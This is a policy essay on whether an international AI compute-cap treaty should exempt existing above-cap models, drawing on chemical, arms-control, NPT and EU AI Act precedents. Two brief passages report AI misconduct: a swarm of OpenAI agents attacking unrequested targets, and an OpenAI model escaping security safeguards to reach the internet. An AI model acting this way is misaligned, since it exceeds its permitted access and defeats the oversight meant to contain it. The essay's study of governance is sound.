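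The EPA could order tests of an existing chemical only after showing that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, which it often couldn't show without those tests. Schmidt (2016), in *TSCA 2.0*, reports that by 2011 the agency had issued rules to control nine chemicals. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* counts five chemicals or classes of chemicals that the agency had banned or limited. Even nine is fewer than one in 6,000 of the chemicals on the market in 1976.

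The EPA tried to ban asbestos products in 1989, when asbestos was already known to cause cancer. Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 an appeals court ruled that the agency had not properly considered less burdensome measures, such as warning labels. According to Schmidt, the agency never again attempted a comprehensive ban under the 1976 law.

In effect, existing chemicals became acceptable without anyone deciding that they were safe. The MIRI draft has a similar imbalance. A developer needs inspectors' approval for a sizeable new training run, but the owner of an old model can keep running it without providing any evidence of its safety. Anyone who wanted the model withdrawn would have to justify withdrawing it, perhaps without access to it. A drafter could correct this by allowing owners to keep using above-cap models only if they open them to testing.

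Congress reformed the law in 2016, forty years after passing it. By then several states had adopted their own chemical rules, and manufacturers were struggling to keep up with them. Schmidt reports that this frustration led the industry's trade association to accept that reform was urgent. Something similar could happen with AI, because Miotti's draft expressly allows countries to adopt stricter rules than the treaty. A company facing a dozen national restrictions on the same old model might prefer a single international one.

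The reform required the EPA to review existing chemicals, but according to EPA (2022), the agency completed only one of its first ten evaluations on time because its funding had stayed largely unchanged. An AI treaty body would have a far easier job, since only 50 to 100 models were above MIRI's limit in mid-2025, compared with 62,000 chemicals. Even several times as many models would be manageable. The chemicals case is therefore a strong warning about where to place the burden of proof, but a weaker one about whether a review is practical.

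### A missile freeze that came before cuts

Arms control offers a test of whether negotiators get stuck at the level they start from. The SALT I agreement of 1972 froze the number of American and Soviet strategic missile launchers, leaving existing weapons in place much as MIRI would leave existing models.

The two countries did later agree to cuts. In 1987 they banned most missiles with ranges between those of battlefield and intercontinental weapons, and in 1991 they signed START after nine years of intermittent talks. So the 1972 level was not permanent, though nineteen years passed between the freeze and START. The Cold War was ending by 1991, and relations between the two governments probably did more to bring about the cuts than anything in SALT I.

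The freeze was also weak because it limited launchers but not warheads. Both countries fitted several warheads to each missile, so their arsenals grew while the number of launchers stayed fixed. A cap that counts only the compute used in new training runs could go wrong in the same way if developers kept improving old models through post-training and inference.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows that states can agree to immediate cuts instead of making the existing level permanent. Its parties listed by name the warships they would scrap. But the treaty also stopped nearly all construction of new battleships for ten years, and navies spent much of that time modernising the ones they had kept. Many of those ships were still in service in the Second World War, long after they would normally have been replaced.

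### Do copyable weights justify a different rule?

Scher and colleagues cite the Washington treaty and START as precedents but don't ask anyone to scrap a model. One possible defence of this position is that deleting a model is harder to verify than scrapping a ship. When a navy broke up a battleship, its rivals could confirm that it was gone, and a replacement took years to build. A developer can delete a model in front of inspectors and keep a hidden copy. DeepSeek-V3's weights, for example, would fit on an ordinary one-terabyte drive.

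This is a good reason not to rely on a duty to destroy weights, but a much weaker reason to leave the models in service, as START shows. START barred each country from deploying more than 6,000 warheads on its long-range missiles and bombers, but did not require it to destroy the warheads it removed. Warheads are small and easy to hide, so inspectors concentrated on the missiles and bombers that carried them. Scher and colleagues note that the parties carried out hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years.

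Data centres could play the same role for AI. A stored copy of a large model can't serve millions of people until somebody loads it onto many chips, which inspectors would already be monitoring under the MIRI draft. Withdrawing a model from service would therefore resemble what START did with warheads. The parties could agree to it without proving that every copy was gone, and only small private clusters would remain out of reach.

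Another difference between weights and ships does help MIRI's case. A country that leaves an arms treaty needs years to rebuild scrapped ships, but a company could put a withdrawn model back into service within days, so withdrawing models gives less lasting protection. This matters because arms treaties can break down or expire. Finke recounts that several parties to the Washington treaty broke it in spirit or outright, and that Japan eventually gave notice to leave. Russia suspended its participation in START's successor, which has since expired. On the other hand, governments may find it easier to accept a measure that they can undo.

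A better defence of MIRI's rule is that existing models differ from battleships and warheads in their danger and everyday use. The treaties targeted those weapons because they were dangerous in themselves, and civilians didn't use them daily. MIRI thought the models of 2025 were not yet dangerous enough to withdraw, and many people rely on such models for their work. That is a sensible reason to treat them differently, but it would no longer apply to a model that evaluators found to be dangerous, and the physical difference between weights and ships wouldn't justify exempting that model either.

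### Who can lower the cap

Supporters of leaving existing models in place can reply that a cap is easy to lower if it starts too high. The two drafts would lower it in different ways.

| | Miotti | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Regular procedure | A conference of the parties reviews the cap at least once a year; a future agency would adjust it | The technical body proposes a change, and the United States or China can veto it |
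| Emergency change to the cap | None specified | The technical body's director can change it at once if waiting poses a security risk |
| If the parties disagree | Not specified, so the cap presumably stays where it is | An emergency change lapses after 30 days |
| Effect on an old model above the new limit | Nobody may possess or use it | None, unless somebody wants to train it further |

An annual review could be too slow. If methods improve threefold a year, the cap has to fall by two-thirds each year to keep the best permitted model at the same capability. A sudden advance like the transformer could do more damage, since the parties might not meet to review the cap for almost a year. In 30 days, methods that improve threefold a year get only about 9% better, and methods that improve tenfold a year get about 21% better.

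MIRI's procedure is faster but favours the existing limit. After 30 days, an emergency cut needs the approval of the Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China. If either objects, the old limit returns. Article III doesn't specify whether the director could order the cut again. The parties could reverse this default by letting an emergency cut stand until both countries agreed to cancel it. An overcautious director could then make unnecessary cuts, but the parties could reduce that risk by requiring published evidence for every cut.

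A falling cap also becomes harder to enforce. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a cap that started at 10²⁴ FLOP would have to drop to 10²² FLOP after about 4.2 years to hold capability steady. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could complete a training run of that size in about a week.

More importantly, lowering MIRI's cap would extend the lead of models already in use without removing any of them. By the catch-up formula, a tenfold cut in the cap lengthens the wait by ln(10) ÷ ln(*e*), where *e* is again the yearly improvement in methods. If methods improve threefold a year, the cut adds 2.1 years, so a model trained with 100 times the original cap would stay ahead for 6.3 years instead of 4.2. If they improve tenfold a year, it adds one year.

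Miotti's draft has the opposite effect because it also prohibits possession and use. Each time the parties lowered the cap, more models would become illegal, including some that developers had trained lawfully under the treaty. A company could spend heavily on a permitted model and have to delete it a year later. Owners would lobby against every reduction, and the annual review might usually leave the cap unchanged.

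A treaty could avoid both problems if the parties lowered the training cap to control new models and separately used test results to decide whether a particular old model could stay in use. The MIRI draft has no procedure for making that decision about old models. Its director's emergency powers cover the compute thresholds, the size of monitored clusters and the boundaries of restricted research, but they don't let the director order a company to stop running an old model that has turned out to be dangerous.

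### Whether old models would retire by themselves

A second reply is that AI models become obsolete too quickly to need removing. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT less than two years after releasing it. At that speed, an exemption for 2026 models would soon cover products that few people wanted.

The comparison with a power plant then looks unfair, but cars, which are replaced much faster, are also relevant. American emissions rules applied mainly to new cars, making them more expensive and encouraging people to keep old ones. Stavins cites a 1986 assessment by Crandall, Gruenspecht and colleagues, who warned that this could partly or fully cancel the benefit of tighter standards "for a considerable period". Rules aimed at new products could therefore slow turnover even where it is normally quick.

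GPT-4o became obsolete because OpenAI had trained something better. Under a cap, old models would be replaced this way only if models trained within the limit could surpass them. Finke expects progress to continue under a compute cap alone, in which case the strongest old models would probably lose their lead within a few years. Their successors would often be smaller and so cheaper to run, which would give companies a reason to switch. Companies would then not stay dependent on particular models, though capability would keep rising above its existing level.

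But if MIRI's research restrictions worked, the best old models would keep their lead as long as the treaty lasted, which could be decades. The restrictions also cover the design of more efficient AI chips, so cheaper hardware would not reduce that lead. Companies could still replace worn-out chips, because the draft allows chip production to continue.

Even then, some of the old models would fall out of use as users moved from the weaker ones to the stronger ones. Perhaps only a handful of above-cap models would remain in regular use. But those would be the most capable ones, which a later government would be most likely to want to withdraw.

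Old models would also gradually fall behind events, because their training data stops at a certain date. Owners could delay this by connecting a model to a search engine or training it on newer text. MIRI's post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP would allow a good deal of updating. By the usual rule of thumb, the number of new tokens on which a company could train DeepSeek-V3 is:

10²³ ÷ (6 × 37 × 10⁹) ≈ 4.5 × 10¹¹

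That is about 450 billion tokens, or 3% of the text the model originally learned from. If the limit applied separately to each run, an owner could keep the model up to date indefinitely. If it applied to all further training combined, the owner would eventually use up the allowance, and the model would go out of date. The same allowance would cover fewer tokens for a larger model, so the largest models would tend to go out of date first.

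Specialised models could also reduce dependence on old models. The MIRI draft allows research on applications such as medical diagnosis, so a hospital might replace an old general-purpose model with a better, permitted medical one. General assistants and programming tools would be harder to replace, because a model that matched the best old ones across so many tasks would be the kind the treaty was written to prevent. For those uses, a treaty with an effective research ban can't rely on old models becoming obsolete, so its parties would have to decide when to retire them.

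## Test the objection that the cap loses credibility

A rule is credible if people expect others to keep it and expect someone to enforce it. An international cap depends on credibility more than most laws do, because there is no world police force to enforce it and each government's willingness to obey depends largely on what it thinks its rivals will do. People who say that exempting existing models would ruin the cap's credibility may have any of three complaints in mind: that stronger models in daily use make the limit look arbitrary, that the exemption favours countries and companies that already have such models, or that it rewards anyone who hurries to train another one before the cut-off date.

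A simple calculation helps to separate these complaints. Suppose a government is considering a secret training run that would gain it *B*, and that it would lose *L* if inspectors caught it, which it thinks will happen with probability *p*. It has reason to obey as long as:

*p* × *L* > *B*

If the government would gain $10 billion by breaking the cap and lose $50 billion if punished (both figures are invented), it obeys when it puts the chance of punishment above 20%. An exemption can weaken the cap by raising *B*, the gain from breaking it. If rivals' exempt models make catching up worth $15 billion, the chance of punishment has to exceed 30%. A rule that inspectors visibly fail to enforce weakens the cap by lowering *p*, the chance of punishment the government expects.

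### A limit far below models in daily use

If inspectors found a company partway through an unauthorised run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, its lawyers would point out that xAI's Grok 4 took about 250 times as much compute to train and that anyone can still subscribe to it. They would ask why the company's smaller model is dangerous if Grok 4 is acceptable.

The cap is a precaution, not an estimate of where danger begins, which MIRI admits it doesn't know. So a government can consistently hold that Grok 4 has turned out to be tolerable and that nobody should train an unknown model without permission.

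The Threshold Test Ban Treaty worked this way. It limited tests to 150 kilotons but let the United States and the Soviet Union keep much larger warheads. In the 1980s American officials accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, and the two sides argued for years about how to estimate the size of an explosion from its seismic waves. The larger warheads played little part in that dispute.

The MIRI draft presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, which makes the answer harder to give. The company in the example could reply that a model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP is unlikely to be superintelligent. The presumption is somewhat reasonable, since a developer with innocent aims could have asked for permission, but it could lead to an argument about danger that the treaty doesn't need. The treaty would be better if it punished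 unauthorised training itself and described the limit as precautionary in the preamble.

No preamble would protect the cap's reputation if an exempt model caused a disaster. In his September essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic described a swarm of AI agents from OpenAI that carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei thinks a more capable swarm, equally misaligned, could have caused catastrophic damage. If an exempt model did something similar while governments were prosecuting start-ups for training far weaker ones, the public could fairly conclude that the treaty restricted the wrong models. So this version of the objection is weak only while the exempt models are safe enough.

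### Latecomers and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

An exemption would let the United States and China keep models that a country starting later could not lawfully build. Governments have lived with a similar arrangement for more than half a century. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968, defines a nuclear-weapon state in Article IX as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified. Every other party promises never to acquire nuclear weapons.

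The countries that gave up the option got two main things in return. Article IV supports their access to peaceful nuclear technology. Under Article VI, all parties undertake to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. Article VI sets no deadline or number of warheads, so the five nuclear powers can say they are complying as long as they are willing to negotiate.

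The treaty's ban on acquiring nuclear weapons has held up fairly well. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 before testing a bomb. India objected from the start that the treaty discriminated against latecomers. But more than 180 countries have accepted the lesser status, including South Africa, which dismantled the bombs it had built and joined in 1991. The treaty isn't the only reason, since many of these countries had American protection or little interest in having a bomb.

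The disarmament promise has done much worse. The world had about 38,000 nuclear warheads when the treaty came into force in 1970 and about 70,000 in 1986. The total has since fallen to roughly 12,000, mostly because Washington and Moscow cut their arsenals as the Cold War ended and afterwards, but all five of the original nuclear powers still have nuclear weapons. Critics call this shortfall the "disarmament deficit", as in the title of the Arms Control Association's *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026).

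The parties meet every few years to review the treaty, and their last three conferences, in 2015, 2022 and 2026, ended in deadlock. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes each deadlock to a single regional issue, which this year was Iran, rather than to the unequal bargain. Resentment over disarmament persists, though. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, lists disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses among the matters that still divide the parties.

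An unequal rule can therefore stay credible for decades, in the sense that most countries expect most others to keep it. The part that lost credibility was Article VI, the privileged countries' vague promise to give up their advantage later. A drafter who wants latecomers to accept an exemption for existing AI models should be wary of offering them a similarly vague promise.

A compute cap would in some ways be fairer than the NPT. The NPT exempts countries, so the five recognized nuclear powers could keep building new warheads after 1967. MIRI's rule exempts only particular models, so American and Chinese companies would have to stop large training runs like everyone else. Latecomers could also use the exempt models. Nuclear powers don't sell access to their warheads, but a Brazilian company can download DeepSeek-V3 or pay to use Claude.

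Access through a foreign company is less secure than ownership, though, because the company or its government can cut it off. The inequality would also last longer if the treaty's research restrictions worked, because capped models couldn't catch up. A government that expected both a cutoff and a lasting inequality would have a stronger motive to cheat, or to stay outside the treaty as India stayed outside the NPT. The second version of the objection therefore raises a serious problem about who will sign, but the NPT suggests that negotiators can manage it.

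### Racing to beat the cut-off date

When the NPT opened for signature, its cutoff date for nuclear-weapon status was already eighteen months in the past, so no country could qualify by rushing to test a bomb. An AI treaty could easily encourage a similar rush to train models above the cap.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty gave its parties time to rush through large tests before its limit took effect. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in July 1974, but the 150-kiloton limit applied only from 31 March 1976. The United States broke no rule when it carried out a series of tests well above the limit in the months before that date, the last of them in March 1976.

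An exemption would grow even if AI developers didn't rush to train larger models before the cut-off. If frontier training compute is multiplied by *g* each year and the cut-off comes *T* years after negotiations begin, the training compute of the largest exempt model grows by a factor of *g*ᵀ. Estimates of *g* have usually been between four and five, and Epoch AI's November 2026 update puts it at five. METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before concerns capability, not training compute, so it isn't an estimate of *g*.

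A treaty might take one to two years to enter into force. The NPT took twenty months from its opening for signature, after years of negotiation. The table applies the two growth rates to the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Time until the cut-off date | Fourfold growth a year | Fivefold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 times, or 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 5 times, or 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
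| 18 months | 8 times, or 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 11 times, or 5.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 2 years | 16 times, or 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 25 times, or 1.25 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

The FLOP figures are probably too low, because Grok 4 dates from July 2025 and somebody may have trained a much larger model since. The multiples, however, don't depend on the starting point.

Each multiple also lengthens how long the old models stay ahead. Under the catch-up formula, a 25-fold increase adds ln(25) ÷ ln(*e*) years, where *e* is the yearly improvement in methods. That is 2.9 years if methods improve threefold a year and 1.4 years if they improve tenfold. A drafter who accepted the exemption when Grok 4 was the largest old model could find that the negotiations had lengthened the wait by about half, at either rate.

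All of this growth would happen if companies carried on as they are, and an approaching cut-off date would give them a reason to go faster. Suppose a company normally uses a fifth of its chips for its largest training run and keeps them on it for three months. If it used three-fifths of them for six months, the run would be six times as large. These proportions are invented, and a real company would have trouble keeping so many chips busy on one run or neglecting its customers for that long. But companies have spent enormous sums for leads of a few months, and this run would give the company a model that no competitor could lawfully match, possibly for decades.

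Haste would also affect safety. The MIRI draft would limit post-training of existing models so tightly that developers would want to finish nearly all of it before the cut-off date. In post-training, developers do much of the work of teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests and follow instructions honestly. A company short of time would probably prioritize reinforcement learning that made the model more capable, because it couldn't add much of that later. The newest exempt models would then be the most capable and the least carefully made.

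Latecomers could join the race too, and doing so would be cheap at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. An Nvidia H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed, so 1,000 of them running at 40% of that would pass the limit in 29 days. At a rental price of $2 to $3 an hour for each chip, the run would cost $1.4 million to $2.1 million, not counting staff, data or failed attempts. Dozens of governments and hundreds of companies could afford that. A model the size of Grok 4 would cost 500 times as much, or roughly $1 billion, so most latecomers' exempt models would be far behind the best ones. Inspectors would still have many more old models to watch.

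The incentive to rush is the most damaging of the three complaints, because it could make the world more dangerous before the cap applied. Withdrawing every above-cap model would remove the incentive, since even a model finished the week before the treaty took effect would have to be withdrawn. Exempting only models trained before some past date would also remove it, provided developers believed negotiators would keep to that date. If the largest companies trained new models after the date and then persuaded their governments to move it, developers would expect it to move again.

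### An order that nobody can enforce

Withdrawal has credibility problems of its own, starting with open weights. On the day Miotti's ban on possession took effect, an unknown number of people in nearly every country would be breaking it with private copies that inspectors couldn't find. Governments would then have reason to lower their estimate of *p* for the whole treaty, including the ban on new training, which inspectors could enforce much better.

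This argument works against a blanket ban on possession, which would make the inspectors look helpless, but it doesn't rule out narrower orders. An order to withdraw a closed model would be believable because inspectors could check it. An order to websites to stop hosting an open model would also be believable if the treaty admitted that private copies would survive.

A treaty also loses credibility if the countries that matter most stay out. In 2017, 122 governments, frustrated by the slow progress under Article VI, voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which removes the NPT's inequality by banning possession for everyone. More than seventy countries have joined it, but none of the nine with nuclear weapons has. The NPT required much less of the nuclear powers, and the five it recognises all joined eventually, although France and China waited until 1992.

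An AI treaty would need at least the United States and China, and the American president dislikes even a slowdown. When reporters asked about a slowdown on 13 September 2026, Donald Trump said he wanted to keep the American lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, accepted the need for "some guardrails" but worried about losing the country's edge. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judged significant legislation or global cooperation unlikely before a major incident.

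These statements count against any strict cap, whether or not it covers existing models. Still, it would be harder to win support for switching off the models that make up the American lead than for not building larger ones, because switching them off would take away something that voters and companies already have. Amodei's preferred precedent supports this too. He compares a speed limit on AI to Cold War treaties that capped missiles "while preserving each country's deterrent", as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports. Those treaties let each side keep a large force, unlike those that required scrapping weapons. He considers even a speed limit on self-improving AI one of the hardest things for Washington and Beijing to agree on, much harder than a ban on using AI to make biological weapons.

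The American and Chinese governments do cooperate on AI to some extent. In September they agreed to a hotline for reporting AI incidents to each other, which Amodei (2026) welcomes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. But a hotline requires much less of them than a treaty would, especially a treaty that required either country to retire its best models.

### How the laboratories slowed down in 2026

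The leading AI companies have recently shown some willingness to hold back, which might suggest that they would cooperate with a treaty. This began with an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", in which more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the American government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if necessary. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter within hours. Both then announced training pauses, which some people in the industry credited to the letter, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI also had a more immediate reason to pause. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after one of them got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

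On 12 September the leaders of four rival laboratories backed slower development within nine hours of one another. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei published his essay at ten in the morning, and that Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all endorsed it or its general direction by the evening. None of them endorsed a cap. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China allowed.

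The White House answered at the end of the month with a one-page accord. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, and Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation, with outside evaluators, oversight by independent boards and a vague reference to future laws. Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

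Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei announced that it had put off pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. No particular incident prompted the decision, and the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, which delayed some launches. The company is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research, a much shorter wait than Amodei recommends for legislation.

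Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, found that Anthropic still offered its current models at the start of December, "with nothing withdrawn". The newest, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, were released on 9 November, eight weeks after Amodei's call to slow down. Anthropic, at least, made the same distinction as MIRI between building the next model and using existing ones, though voluntarily and without a FLOP limit.

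Critics doubted the companies' motives. In September Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, their statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules written in their own favour. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asked whether the industry should police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. After the November announcement, Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic was still racing to superintelligence and that the safety standard it wanted others to copy was "woefully inadequate".

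Anthropic's delay partly answers Sacks, since the company acted alone and before any law required it to. In the essay, Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. With compute growing fivefold a year, though, a six-week delay makes a difference of only roughly 20% in the size of a training run (5^(6/52) ≈ 1.2). Anthropic also continued its smaller experiments, which Amodei expects to make up some of the lost time.

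Investors did not appear to mind either. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 15.9% on the day the company announced the delay. Other news may have moved the price, but I see no sign here that the company accepted the kind of loss a treaty would impose.

A more basic difference is that Anthropic can end its delay whenever it likes. A company that voluntarily pauses training for six weeks can watch its rivals and resume if they race ahead. A treaty would require it to give up large training runs for years and trust inspectors to stop everyone else. Amodei has rejected that kind of commitment, and repeated in November that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable".

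A cut-off date could reverse Anthropic's incentives. Suppose a treaty under negotiation had promised to exempt every model trained by the end of January 2027. By waiting from November to January, Anthropic might then have missed its only chance to train the next model, so caution would have meant giving up far more. The conduct of late 2026 is therefore poor evidence that companies would not rush to beat a cut-off, because they had no such reason to rush then.

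### What the public thinks

Public support could make a strict treaty more credible, since governments are less likely to abandon a popular rule. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a poll of 2,140 American adults by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, conducted from 24 to 28 September. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, 8% thought too slowly and about a quarter thought the pace was right, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said "too quickly". Eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control.

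The published results include no question about withdrawing existing models. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast could support a ban on larger training runs but oppose losing the assistant already on their phone. Others may want some of today's models gone. A pollster could find out by naming a familiar product and asking whether people would accept losing it under an international agreement. Without that answer, the 64% figure shows support for slowing down, but not for either applying the cap to models people already use or exempting them.

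## Write the terms on which existing models stay

A treaty that lets above-cap models stay in use has to specify which models qualify, what their owners may do with them and when the permission ends. The five invented models below show the effect of each choice under an imaginary treaty that caps training compute at 10²⁴ FLOP. In this example, governments announce the negotiations on 1 January 2027, sign the treaty on 1 January 2028 and bring it into force on 1 July 2028.

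| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | History |
|---|---|---|
| Open model | 4 × 10²⁴ | Its developer published the weights in May 2025 |
| Public model | 10²⁶ | A company has sold access since June 2026 and keeps the weights to itself |
| Unreleased model | 5 × 10²⁶ | Training ended in March 2027, and only the developer's staff use it |
| Unfinished model | 5 × 10²⁶ so far, of a planned 10²⁷ | Training began in March 2028 and is half done when the treaty takes effect |
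| Small model | 5 × 10²³ | A company distilled it from the public model's answers in late 2027 |

The small model is under the cap, but it belongs in the example because it learned much of what it can do from a model over the cap.

### Permission is not a finding of safety

The treaty should state the basis on which these models may stay, for example: "Permission to use a model under this Article is not a finding that the model is safe, and gives nobody a right to continue using it."

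The MIRI draft has no such clause. Its preamble says the parties seek "to preserve access to the benefits of artificial intelligence systems", and in their abstract, Scher and colleagues describe current AI applications as safe. If governments later tried to remove the public model, its owner could cite both passages.

The first half of the clause is also accurate, because nobody can certify a model as safe. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, reports that researchers don't yet know how to make tests of AI models valid, reliable and comprehensive. Rewording a prompt can change a model's score a good deal, and testers can't anticipate every way a model might cause harm. The review cites Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, as saying that evaluations can't currently serve as certification.

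The second half is about compensation. Scher and colleagues note that the American government could seize AI chips under its constitutional power to take private property, but would have to pay for them. The owner of a withdrawn model might demand payment too. The clause wouldn't defeat every such claim, but it would make it harder for a company to argue that it had relied on permanent permission.

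Drafters would know the clause was too weak if companies began quoting the treaty in advertisements or in court as evidence that their models were safe, and judges accepted that evidence.

### How the EU treated models already on the market

The EU's AI Act is the best working example of transition rules for AI. The European Commission confirms that providers of general-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Providers of newer models had to comply from the start. The open model's developer would therefore have until August 2027, while the public model's owner would have had no extra time.

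A provider who meets these duties can go on selling the model. Extra time would never bring the public model under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, so a treaty's drafters can't copy the Act's grace period. They can choose whether to copy the way the Act separates old products from new ones.

The Act sorts general-purpose models by when they went on the market, not by when training ended. High-risk systems, which are those for sensitive uses such as hiring, education and migration, are exempt if they are already on the market when the duties begin, but only until their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A third rule gave providers of older systems that generate text, images, audio or video four months, until 2 December 2026, to start marking their output as AI-made.

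The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The current text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, keeps both dates for general-purpose models, but the high-risk duties now start later. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new start dates as December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. According to the legal guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the duties for stand-alone systems had been due to start on 2 August 2026.

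The postponement also enlarged the exemption. The Act exempts high-risk systems that are on the market when the duties begin, so a hiring system launched in early 2027 is now exempt. A treaty that exempts every model trained before it enters into force would have the same flaw, because more models would qualify with each delay in ratification.

The August 2027 deadline may also come under pressure. PPC Land reports that the Commission already concedes in its guidelines that providers "may face various challenges" in meeting it.

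### Choosing the cut-off date

The MIRI draft draws the line at entry into force. It counts any training of "an AI created before this Agreement entered into force" as post-training. That date is easy to identify, and companies keep everything they trained while it was lawful to do so. In the example, though, the open, public and unreleased models would all qualify as existing models, and perhaps the half-trained weights of the unfinished one would too.

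Using the date of signature would exclude the unfinished model, whose training began two months later. Using the date of the announcement would also exclude the unreleased model, leaving only the open and public ones. The announcement is the best of the three dates because it gives companies no time to rush. The drawback is that a model a company trained lawfully in 2027 would become unusable in July 2028. However, the company would have had fair warning, and the treaty would only forbid later use of the model, not punish its training.

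Proving which models existed on 1 January 2027 is harder. A company could train a model that summer and claim it was finished the previous December. To prevent this, governments could ask developers to deposit a hash of each model's weights within a month of the announcement. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and changing even one weight would produce a different string. The deposited hash would show that those exact weights existed by the deposit date without revealing anything about them.

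The two main governments, the United States and China, could also check each other's claims against earlier records. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) sketches a path to a treaty in which they periodically disclose what their most consequential systems can do and notify each other of major training runs well before they agree on any limits.

Hashes would also close a gap that opens after the treaty takes effect. The MIRI draft gives governments 120 days to declare their chip clusters. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 100,000 H100 chips can perform 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours, so a hidden cluster of that size could finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 116 days. Its owner could then claim that the model was trained before the treaty took effect. Scher and colleagues expect governments to register clusters that large on the first day, and hiding one would be difficult. Even if someone did hide one,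 a model without a deposited hash would fail the test.

The treaty should set one calendar date as the cut-off for everyone. If it said "before the Agreement enters into force for that Party", a country that joined in 2031 could claim an exemption for every model it had trained until then.

The rule would be failing if governments began asking to move the date for a particular company, or if developers kept presenting models without hashes and giving convincing explanations of how the records were lost.

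### Unreleased models and unfinished runs

The MIRI draft counts a model as old if it was "created" before the treaty, even if it has not been released. The EU's phrase "placed on the market" would exclude an unreleased model from the exemption, which suits a treaty better here. The best reason for keeping old models is that many people have used them for a long time and researchers have seen the results. Nobody outside the company has used an unreleased model or depends on it, so keeping it out of use would cost its owner a lot of money but disrupt few other people.

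But if models qualify by being released, a company could launch an untested model the day before the cut-off date. To prevent this, the treaty could require a model to have been generally available for at least six months by then. The public model, on sale since June 2026, would just qualify, but a model offered only in a trial with ten chosen customers would not.

Some states might refuse to sign a treaty with a release rule, because the rule would also exclude any above-cap model that an army or intelligence agency had built in secret. The MIRI draft allows less intrusive inspection at sensitive sites, which might make the rule tolerable to them. Exempting secret models would be much worse, since the treaty would then permit the strongest models that nobody else could examine.

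The developer should put the unreleased model into monitored storage. Requiring deletion would achieve little, because inspectors can't prove that no copy remains. Evaluators should still be able to run the model, partly to learn how capable the most advanced models had become before the cap. Lifland and colleagues' simplest proposal, a temporary pause on improving frontier models, also explicitly covers internal models, and they suggest letting outside testers evaluate those models.

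Training of the unfinished model has to stop whether or not its half-trained weights are defined as "an AI created before" the treaty. If they are, the rest of the run is post-training, which the MIRI draft limits to 10²³ FLOP. The developer needs another 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 5,000 times that limit. If they aren't, the run is a new one far above the cap. Under Article IV, a government that discovers such a run must halt it, and the developer may resume only with the technical body's approval.

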